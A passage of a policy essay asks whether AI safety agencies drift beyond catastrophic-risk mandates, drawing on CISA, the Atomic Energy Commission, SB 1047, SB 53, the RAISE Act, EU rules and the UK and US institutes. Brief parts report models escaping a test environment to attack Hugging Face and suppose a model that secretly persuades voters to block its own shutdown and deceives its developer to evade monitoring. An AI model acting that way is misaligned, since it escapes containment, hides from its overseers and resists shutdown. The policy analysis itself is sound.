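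The second Trump administration ended the work. Kristi Noem, the incoming homeland security secretary, told senators in January 2025 that "CISA has gotten far off mission", the Daily Herald reported. The next month, while reviewing the agency's election work, the department put on leave staff who had worked on misinformation and foreign influence operations, according to Nextgov's *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the department had reassigned members of the election security team and that some had left the government.

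The cuts also reached work that nobody had called censorship. In March 2025, CISA (2025) wrote to a member of Congress that it had paused all its election security activities until the review was finished. It also stopped funding several activities of a centre through which election officials shared information about threats. It promised that those officials would still get the same help as operators of other infrastructure. According to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025), by October the agency had lost a third of its workforce to buyouts and early retirements and faced further layoffs. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) put the total at roughly 1,000 jobs.

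The dispute over speech can't explain all of this, because the administration was shrinking much of the federal government at the time. But the dispute made CISA an easy target, and voting machines also lost some of their protection. Critics of mission creep mostly worry about harm from the added task. CISA's experience suggests that an agency that takes on a new task can also lose the support it needs for its original one. That risk should worry people who want an AI agency to prevent extinction even more than it worries people who don't want the agency at all.

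The Department of Homeland Security closed its Disinformation Governance Board much faster. It announced the board in April 2022 as a working group to coordinate its offices' work on disinformation. Opponents compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The department insisted that the board would have no power over anyone's speech, but suspended it after three weeks and abolished it in August. The board had a name and a director for opponents to attack, whereas few people had heard of switchboarding. The advisory council that told the department it didn't need the board also defended countering disinformation as part of CISA's mission. The underlying work therefore continued after the board closed, and CISA kept a team for it until 2025.

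CISA's mission clearly crept, but the agency is weak evidence for a ratchet because its work on speech stopped after about seven years. However, the work stopped because a president wanted it to, and a later president could restart it. The Senate committee recommended that Congress pass a law restricting officials' influence over moderation decisions, which would be harder to undo than a president's decision.

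The biggest difference between CISA and a possible AI agency is how their scope can change. CISA helps protect critical infrastructure, and Johnson could add elections to that category with an announcement. Congress could give an AI agency a closed list of dangers that no secretary could expand, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A statute that only mentioned "AI safety" would not set this limit. An AI agency that could block a model's release would also have more power than CISA, which could only ask platforms to act.

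### The commission that promoted what it regulated

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime bomb programme. The commission owned the country's reactors and bomb material, and the law treated new information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment a scientist produced it. In 1954, while President Eisenhower was promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy abroad, Congress let private companies build and run reactors. It made the commission responsible for both encouraging and licensing these companies.

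Elected politicians wanted a nuclear power industry and wrote both duties into the statute. Strictly speaking, this was a new mandate rather than mission creep, because nobody reinterpreted the wording of an existing one. But it damaged the commission's reputation more than any other addition to its mandate.

Other people also widened the commission's work. Scientists at its Livermore laboratory promoted Plowshare, a programme to test whether nuclear explosions could dig harbours or release natural gas. It never led to a commercial use, and the government closed it in 1977. In 1971 a federal appeals court added environmental review to the commission's duties. The commission had previously insisted that it had no authority over the hot water that reactors discharge into rivers, much as Wilson would expect of an agency protecting its way of working. The commission's duty to study what radiation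 does to living things also led its biologists into genetics, and in the 1980s its successor, the Department of Energy, helped launch the Human Genome Project, an expansion far removed from bombs that few people would want undone.

There is good evidence that the commission's promotional job interfered with its regulatory one. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. A mid-1960s follow-up study of much larger reactors found that the toll could be far higher, but the commission didn't release it until 1973. In public hearings starting in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind its rules for emergency cooling, which has to keep a damaged reactor's core from melting.

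The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave the commission's safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and its weapons and research work to an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. One motive was the commission's conflict of interest in both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Another was the 1973 oil embargo, which led Presidents Nixon and Ford to seek a single agency for federal energy research. The embargo thus helped break up an agency that had grown out of an earlier crisis, but the agency's main powers all passed to its successors.

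People still dispute whether the split improved regulation. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator. Later critics complained of the opposite, pointing out that the regulator approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Utilities had already begun cancelling orders by the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the regulator was probably only part of the reason. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. This moves the regulator back towards the promotional role its predecessor was given in 1954, though it falls well short of a duty to promote reactors.

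### Did the institutions persist, or did the danger?

Coyne and Hall's *The Nuclear Ratchet* is about nuclear weapons. In Hall and Yonk's summary, the Nazi and Soviet threats increased the scope of government as well as its scale. The wartime institutions outlasted the war. For example, Los Alamos, the laboratory the army opened in 1943 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, still designs nuclear weapons.

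The years between 1945 and 1949 are the best evidence for a ratchet. Germany and Japan had surrendered, and no other country had a bomb until the Soviet test of August 1949. With the original emergency over, Congress could have dropped many of the wartime powers, but it put the secrecy and the government monopoly into permanent law, under civilian control. The stockpile grew from 9 warheads in 1946 to 170 in 1949.

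But the danger also persisted. Soviet scientists were working on a bomb throughout those years, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Many American officials expected them to take longer than they did, but few thought they would never succeed. Bomb material is also dangerous whoever the enemy is, so a government would want to guard it even in peacetime. On this view, Congress correctly saw in 1946 that the emergency that created the Manhattan Project had ended and a longer one had started.

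Both views predict that the institutions would last, so individual powers are better evidence for deciding between them. Some of these powers were cut back while the danger was still high. Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors in 1954 and let private companies own reactor fuel from 1964, less than two years after the Cuban missile crisis. The US nuclear stockpile fell by almost nine-tenths, from a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 by September 2023. The secrecy rules have changed much less, so they are a better candidate for a ratchet.

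The arsenal's peak was so high partly because officials overestimated a real danger. In September 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that the United States wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. On a chart, this kind of excess looks the same as a ratchet, but it needs a different remedy. Better intelligence might have prevented it altogether, while an expiry date would have done little to correct an overestimate that Congress shared.

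The nuclear case differs from an AI safety agency mainly because the commission made the weapons itself. When its weapons budget grew, the country got more warheads, and the laboratories and contractors that built them had strong reasons to want more. An AI safety agency would test or restrain models that private companies build, so the growth of the arsenal is a poor guide to how such an agency would grow. It might be a fair guide to how a government programme to build advanced AI would grow.

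The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better comparison because it regulates a dangerous technology without producing it. After more than fifty years, it still deals with reactors, radioactive materials and nuclear waste. Critics often complain that it is too strict and slow, but rarely that it has expanded into other subjects. A critic of an AI agency would therefore have a stronger case citing the commission's power over reactors than its scope.

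## How could a catastrophic-risk mandate reach speech, bias and industrial policy?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept to nuclear matters, probably in part because reactors are easy to recognize. An AI agency's scope would depend much more on the wording of its mandate, because the same model can help design a weapon, screen job applicants and write campaign speeches.

A mandate to prevent catastrophes could reach speech, bias or industrial policy by three routes. The law may define harm or safety so broadly that these subjects already fit. It may let officials add to its list of risks without going back to the legislature. Or the agency may use leverage, for instance by delaying its review of a company's tests for weapons risks until the company changes how its chatbot talks about elections.

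### Broad definitions

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) put all of these subjects in one document. It set eight principles for federal AI policy. One dealt with security dangers such as biological weapons, while others called for protecting workers, preventing discrimination, and stopping dominant firms from using their chips and computing power against competitors.

The part that compelled AI developers looked much narrower. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which presidents normally use to secure supplies for war, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to give the government information. The term covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, "such as by" helping amateurs make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. Because "such as by" introduces examples, the definition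 could also cover other dangers.

The mandate could have reached bias through test results. Developers had to report how their models performed in red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. NIST, the federal standards agency that then housed the US centre, was to write the guidance for these tests, and the order's definition of red-teaming gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of a flaw. If NIST's guidance had included tests for discrimination, developers might have had to report the results under a law about military supplies, though they could have objected that the rule covered only "relevant" tests. The order lasted less than 15 months, ending on 20 January 2025 according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

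Drafters can easily prevent this, as another part of the same order shows. It required the Energy Department to build tools for detecting nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". That wording would have given officials no basis for using the tools to study hiring software.

The order also told NIST to write a guide to the risks of generative AI, which the agency published in July 2024. This generative AI profile lists twelve risks, including information about weapons, "harmful bias" and "information integrity". It was voluntary and separate from the red-teaming guidance, but it suggests what NIST thought belonged in a discussion of AI risk.

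*Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a Cato Institute paper (Inserra, 2024), objected that Biden's AI executive order tried to address doomsday, crime, unemployment, monopoly and inequity all at once. Inserra worried most about speech. He noted that Google had cited the order as an authority in its safety work on Gemini, the model that became notorious in early 2024 for refusing to draw white people. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* treated the citation as a sign of informal government pressure. The citation is weak evidence of pressure, because a company can cite an order that agrees with what it already wanted to do. Inserra attributes the images to Google's own choices.

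A single clause can also open up a narrow definition. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, defined "critical harm" mainly as mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks, or crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, or $500 million of damage from either of the last two. But it also included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, and it required courts to interpret the whole act liberally. The severity requirement would have excluded harms such as rude chatbot replies, but courts would still have had to decide which other harms qualified.

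Fundamental rights entered the European Union's rules on frontier models partly by accident. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the drafters of the AI Act originally wanted to regulate systems with a specific purpose, and for those systems they defined a "serious incident" to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, they added a section on general-purpose models and reused the definition without adapting it. A frontier model that led to unlawful discrimination could therefore trigger a duty to report.

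### Lists that officials can extend

Early versions of SB 1047 would have given a lot of discretion to a new Frontier Model Division. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Division would have charged developers fees, accredited their auditors and issued guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency. It would also have updated the bill's definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

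Dean Ball, whose story about home-schooling parents imagined life inside this Division, had attacked the first version of the bill as "a sweeping regulatory regime" in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. Anthropic, which develops frontier models itself, was less hostile. In an August letter, Anthropic (2024) said one of its main worries had been the Division's power to write prescriptive guidance that the state could enforce before any harm had happened. It considered this too rigid for such a young technology.

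The committee responded to such concerns by saying that the Division's discretion would be "considerably constrained". Any new threshold would have to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards, and the Division couldn't change the rule that a newly trained model had to cost at least $100 million to be covered. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, described the bill as guardrails for "the largest, most powerful AI systems". He also promised the committee further work on the responsibilities of the board that would supervise the Division.

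The committee was right about the thresholds. SB 1047 covered a new model only if it used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training and cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing fell until 10²⁶ operations cost $50 million, any model that cost $100 million would have used at least 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so lowering the computing threshold wouldn't bring any more models under the bill. The blogger Zvi concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that officials could in practice raise the threshold but not lower it. Legislators later added a $10 million minimum for adapted models, which mostly closed the gap that Ball had found.

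The committee's answer did less about Anthropic's worry over guidance. When legislators cut the Division in August, they left the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of issuing the yearly guidance and new binding rules for auditors, both subject to approval by a nine-member board. Zvi pointed out that developers only had to consider the guidance. But a court could have considered whether a developer followed it when judging whether the developer took reasonable care.

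SB 53, which California enacted in 2025 after the veto, gives officials less room to widen its scope. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The law covers weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other crimes, and loss of control, with no catch-all clause for other grave harms. The state's technology department can recommend a new computing threshold each year, but only the legislature can adopt one. The law also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

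A closed list has drawbacks too. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 but notes that the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing, and the new model would fall outside the law.

A more immediate problem is that the list of reportable incidents can leave out serious warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack involving about 700 AI agents. This was a very clear warning about loss of control, but SB 53 generally requires a report on loss of control only if somebody has been killed or injured.

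LawAI wants California to let its emergency services office add categories of reportable incident by regulation, compel records and testimony, and publish what it finds. Governor Newsom has already ordered officials to recommend a wider definition. Pressure to expand SB 53 began in the law's first year, but it comes from an incident of the kind the law was meant to catch, so adding such incidents would correct the list without changing its purpose. The power to add categories by regulation is a bigger step, because a later official could use it for something else.

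The European Commission has already taken such a step in its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches as "serious incidents" although the AI Act's definition doesn't mention them. LawAI approves of this reading because the reporting duty exists to keep regulators informed about systemic risk. Reading a law according to its purpose works well when everyone agrees on the purpose, but otherwise it lets a regulator extend the law to whatever it thinks the purpose implies.

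### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no expiry date. It creates an office, but only through a definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, defines the "office" as one within the Department of Financial Services that implements the act and reports to the department's superintendent.

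The department divides the office's full costs among the large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the act sets no cap on the total. In Niskanen's model, the sponsor pays for the work and so has some reason to check whether it is worth the money. New York's legislators have less reason to check because the developers pay. But these companies are few and rich, and they know roughly what the work should cost, so they are likely to complain if the office overspends.

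The act defines catastrophic risk with a fixed list that the office can't add to. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

But the office can write whatever rules it needs to implement the act, and it may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency". The act's examples, such as information about what happened after an incident, aren't exhaustive, but any extra requirement must fit the act's underlying purpose. A demand for figures on political bias would probably fail that test, since nearly everything else in the act is about catastrophes. But the legislature's opening findings also mention consumer protection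 and public trust, which the office's lawyers could cite to defend the demand. If the demand stood, ignoring it could probably cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, because those fines apply to any document that the act requires.

### Leverage

A company might also give in to a doubtful demand because it needs the agency's goodwill on something else. Inserra warns that agencies with investigative powers can pressure AI developers into consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements. A reader's comment on *Guide to SB 1047* imagined Governor Newsom seeing misinformation from the chatbot Grok and calling the state's attorney general to get it shut down. In this scenario, the attorney general reminds him that the bill deals only with catastrophic harm, but the commenter didn't see how that limit would stop the state from using the bill for unrelated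 purposes.

SB 1047 would have given an unscrupulous attorney general some means of doing so. He could have demanded the company's full safety plan and audit report, looked for a defect, and asked a court to block the model. The judge would have had to agree that the case was about critical harm, but a company a month from launch might have preferred to change Grok's answers rather than fight the case. This scenario and Inserra's are both hypothetical.

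An agency's leverage depends on what it can stop and how fast. New York's rule provides little leverage. It formally forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs, but the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. An agency could demand almost anything if it had the powers proposed in a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The bill, as quoted in The Federalist, would have let a new federal agency declare an emergency, seize models and halt frontier development altogether.

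The European Commission openly uses a milder kind of leverage. Signing the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act is voluntary, but the Commission has told companies that sign to expect "increased trust". The code's list of risks therefore matters more than one would expect of a voluntary code.

### Price lists and computing clusters

Industrial policy has mostly entered these laws during drafting, before any agency existed. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers that sold access to their models to publish uniform prices, and forbidden anticompetitive conduct in setting them. The pricing requirement had no obvious connection to preventing catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack. Legislators removed it in August.

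California's legislators kept CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Representatives of labour organisations, consumer advocates and ethicists would have helped to design it. Wiener said it would promote the growth of the AI industry. The plan survived the veto and is part of SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. California's catastrophic-risk law therefore includes some industrial policy, which legislators put there deliberately.

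The table compares the six texts.

| Text | What it covers | Who may change the list | Can officials compel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control; also "discrimination" and "competition" | The president; the Commerce Department for computing thresholds | Yes, but mainly to obtain reports |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Twelve risks, including weapons information and "harmful bias" | NIST | No |
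| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by models, "other grave harms" | The legislature; an agency and board for computing thresholds | Yes, including court orders to block a model |
| SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other crimes, loss of control | The legislature | Yes: reports, with fines of up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | The legislature; the office may add reporting duties | Yes: reports and payments, with fines of up to $3 million |
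| EU AI Act and code | "Systemic risk", including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation" | EU legislators; the Commission can widen the reading through guidelines | Yes under the act; the code is voluntary |

### A model that persuades voters

Suppose a political consultant uses a frontier model to hold private conversations with four million undecided voters. The model works out what each voter cares about and makes mostly accurate arguments. It changes enough minds to decide the election, with no injuries and no hacking.

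Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers the consultant's campaign, because both cover only large-scale deaths, injuries or property damage. If officials in either state used these laws to regulate it, that would be a clear case of mission creep.

The answer would have been less certain under SB 1047. Its catch-all wording would have let an attorney general argue that a manipulated election is a grave harm to public security, at least as serious as $500 million of damage. The state would probably have lost, because courts usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the examples before it, and an election campaign doesn't look much like a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

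Biden's order might have reached the campaign in a limited way. Until NIST's guidance was ready, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". This phrase was probably about models that operate machines and other programs, but it also describes swinging an election. Even so, the developer would only have had to report tests it had chosen to run, and the rule gave the government no power to stop the conversations.

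The European rules cover this kind of campaign much more directly. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the code lists "harmful manipulation" alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A Commission official who asks a developer that has signed the code how it limits mass persuasion is acting within the original mandate. But the official still has to decide when persuasion becomes harmful, and political campaigns are supposed to make accurate arguments to undecided voters. In the United States, a rule that depended on such a judgement would also face a First Amendment challenge.

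The answer changes if nobody hired the model. Suppose it starts the conversations on its own, hides them from its developer, and tries to elect candidates who will oppose shutting it down. This is close to the central case of what people mean by existential AI risk. Under the RAISE Act, the developer would have to report within 72 hours if the model had deceived it to evade monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody had been hurt. Voters might receive exactly the same messages as before, but officials could act because the model had deceived its developer, without reading the messages or judging their politics.

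Someone who believes existential catastrophes can build up gradually might say that both versions belong in the mandate, since a society that can't hold fair elections will struggle to control AI. A legislature could reasonably take that position, but an agency that adopted it without the legislature would be widening its own mandate.

### Breadth and creep

Many complaints about AI mandates are about their breadth. Biden's order covered discrimination and competition from the first page, so an agency that worked on them was following its instructions. Someone who thinks the government shouldn't regulate bias in AI can object to those instructions, but the order isn't evidence that agencies drift beyond their mandates.

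There is also a good case for a broad mandate. A person who loses a flat or a job because of a biased model has already been harmed, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. False information about where to vote can stop people from voting. Most democracies already have public bodies that deal with discrimination and election fraud, and it would be odd if governments could not address these harms because a computer was involved. If a legislature debates and passes such a mandate, voters know what it covers and can elect someone else if they object.

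This defence works better for the EU's code than for Biden's order. European legislators passed an act that explicitly covers risks to society as a whole, and the code's drafters listed manipulation among them. The order was one president's decision, and his successor cancelled it on his first day in office. The defence hardly works for the EU's reporting duty on fundamental rights, because the legislators reused a definition without adapting it to frontier models.

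California's record is mildly reassuring about legislatures. Between June 2024 and September 2025, its legislators dropped the Division, the price rules and the clause on other grave harms, partly because critics who had read the bill closely objected. No agency existed yet to defend these provisions, so this is weak evidence of whether legislators could remove them from an established one.

The hardest cases arise when a legislature openly gives an agency the power to extend its own list. If California adopted LawAI's proposal and the emergency services office later added election manipulation as a reportable incident, the office would be acting lawfully. It would still be mission creep, because the legislators who passed a law about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had not voted to cover elections. Requiring the legislature to approve each new category would remove most of this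 problem, but the next unforeseen incident might go unreported while legislators argued about it.

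## How have the British and American AI institutes changed?

Britain and the United States both founded their institutes in November 2023 without a statute. Because no law limited the institutes to a fixed list of dangers, ministers in both countries were able to change their work with a letter or a press release. The two histories are the most direct evidence so far on whether a body set up to study catastrophic risks drifts into work on speech, bias and industrial policy, but the evidence is limited because three years is a short time and neither institute can compel a company to do anything.

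### Britain's broad starting list

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government built the UK institute out of its Frontier AI Taskforce, in which it had already invested £100 million, according to Computer Weekly. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI and listed four areas for its first evaluations.

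One focus of the British institute was misuse, including cybercrime, biological and chemical science, and large-scale disinformation. Another was "societal impacts", which covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy. The institute would also test whether companies' safeguards worked, and whether models had abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves. Ministers added that "these focuses are likely to expand" as the institute grew.

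So the British mandate included bias and some questions about speech from the start. The institute could have hired fifty people to study discrimination without any mission creep. Its powers were much narrower than its mandate. The government wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model.

The government wasn't consistent about how much bias mattered. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, told a House of Commons committee that he thought unacceptable bias was a safety risk. But the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said existing national and international efforts were the best way to deal with misinformation and bias. The institute was also too small to cover the whole list in depth. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

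### What Peter Kyle removed

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias, and its AI assurance programme.

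Kyle also added to the institute's work by setting up a criminal misuse team to study crime and security with the Home Office, and by telling the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He kept loss of control on its agenda, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

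This is wrong as a description of the mandate. The 2023 list included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and Sunak had promised that the institute would explore social harms as well as extreme risks. The description is more plausible as an account of how a small staff spent its time, because the government had already said in 2023 that others should handle bias. But the institute did some work on society. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* lists manipulation and social impacts among the subjects the institute had tested. Without a record of how the researchers divided their time, it is hard to know how much work Kyle's decision stopped.

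Critics thought the change narrowed the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from its AI institute's scope, and he doubted that anyone else had a plan to deal with the harms left out. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

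Organisations with an interest in bias and misinformation wanted the institute to keep those subjects, but a minister from a centre-left party removed them. The organisations' complaints therefore make the British case stronger evidence against mission creep.

The criminal misuse team, by contrast, is weak evidence that the remit grew. The 2023 list already included cybercrime, and The Independent noted that crime was part of the existing remit. But Kyle also named fraud and child sexual abuse, which are serious crimes that don't threaten humanity's survival. A critic looking only for work on bias and speech would miss this addition. It came from a minister who wanted help with policing, and hardly anyone objected.

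Observers disagree about whether the renaming expanded or narrowed the institute's mandate. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes a broader mandate that added security threats to the original work on safety. Rachovitsa writes that the institute now focuses only on security, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's letter. She connects the change to Britain's wish to align with the Trump administration. Earlier that week, both governments had refused to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris. Britain said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity and didn't deal with harder questions about national security.

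### Persuasion and emotional reliance

Some social subjects survived the renaming. Rachovitsa complains that "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts" in the institute's public material, and that the institute's new research agenda leaves little room for that subject or for human influence, meaning the ways AI can change what people think and do. The institute has still done some work in these areas.

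In December 2025 the journal *Science* published a set of experiments by institute staff and university researchers, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with chatbots about political issues. The researchers found that extra training and better instructions made the chatbots more persuasive but tended to make them less accurate. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, included a survey in which about a third of respondents in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

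Whether this is mission creep depends on the baseline. Neither subject is new relative to the founding mandate, since the 2023 list included persuasion and psychological impacts, but Kyle's letter described an institute for serious risks with security implications. Political persuasion can fit that description, because a hostile government might use it, but loneliness fits it badly. Ministers may have been happy for the work to continue, or the researchers may have kept a subject that interested them even though the agenda was supposed to have narrowed. The second would be the mild, low-cost creep that the revised version of Niskanen's theory predicts.

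Studying persuasion is also different from policing speech. The institute measured how well chatbots change minds, and it had no authority to regulate what they say. There is a risk that a later government would use the findings to justify a rule about political chatbots, but it would need a legislature or a regulator to make the rule, and it could cite the same findings if a university had produced them alone.

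### More money for the same subject

In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigned the money to testing new systems, research and technical standards, but did not specify how many years it would cover. The same package included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and £70 million for a new centre to find weaknesses in computer networks. The Treasury announced each of these separately from the institute's money. The government therefore set up new bodies for some of its additional AI work instead of giving it all to the institute.

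Five weeks later, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn him about companies' use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

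The letter fits Niskanen's picture of a bureau that promotes demand for its services, since a prime minister who is worried about losing control of AI will want more testing. But the directors sent it just after the Treasury had announced the increase, which would have been an odd time to ask for money. The letter was also about the most extreme risk on the 2023 list, so after three years and a change of governing party, the institute was still using its access to the prime minister to talk about the original danger.

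So far the British institute's power hasn't grown to match its broad mandate. Burnham proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies, and that developers should report incidents quickly. He called these principles the start of a conversation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation get louder. If Parliament made it a regulator, the institute could for the first time misuse its mandate against a company that couldn't refuse to comply.

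### Washington drops "safety"

President Biden's administration created the US centre inside NIST. The centre worked with more than 200 companies, universities and other partners on ways to measure AI risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Other parts of NIST wrote about discrimination, but the centre was moving towards national security before Biden left office. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that brought in experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce was still growing in May 2026.

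President Trump kept the centre after revoking Biden's executive order. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of the centre censoring anyone, and it had never had the power to regulate.

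Much of the centre's work carried over. It would still write voluntary guidelines, make agreements with developers and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that its main role was "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also described the change as continuing the core mission.

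But Lutnick's statement included several tasks that have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. The centre would assess "the state of international AI competition" and how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and look for "malign foreign influence" in the AI of America's adversaries. It would also help oppose burdensome regulation by foreign governments and secure American "dominance" of international standards. Loss of control wasn't among the dangers Lutnick named, although he gave them only as examples.

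*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. Carvao is closer to the truth about the additions, while FedScoop is right about the tests. The centre's scope widened, but its main activity hardly changed.

The duty to help American companies abroad is industrial policy, one of the subjects critics expected an AI safety agency to take on. It also resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's old duty to promote the industry it was supposed to keep safe. The conflict of interest is milder here because the centre doesn't license anyone, but a body that promotes American AI still has a reason to soften its reports on American models.

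At the same time, according to Rachovitsa, NIST told outside scientists who worked with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. She also reports that the American and British institutes tried to rename the international network of such institutes, but that the other members refused. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, the name NIST now uses.

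### The Action Plan and "woke AI"

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also told the US centre to study Chinese models for signs of censorship and Communist Party talking points.

In Dean Ball's story about home-schooling parents, an idle agency gradually changes its work to please legislators. The US centre changed in a simpler way, under a plan that Ball helped write. A new president's staff wrote down what they wanted the centre to study, and it could not refuse.

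On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers shouldn't build into a model's answers. The order assigned the guidance to the White House budget office, not the US centre.

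This order is the clearest case of the federal government using AI policy to influence what models say about politics, and the government did it without a safety agency. It used its power as a customer, as it did with the New Deal contract conditions that Higgs described, though with the politics reversed. A company can avoid the rule by not selling to the government, but few large developers would want to lose such a big customer. Blocking an AI agency would therefore not by itself prevent political pressure on chatbots, because the government can apply that pressure through purchasing instead.

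### Testing DeepSeek for Chinese state narratives

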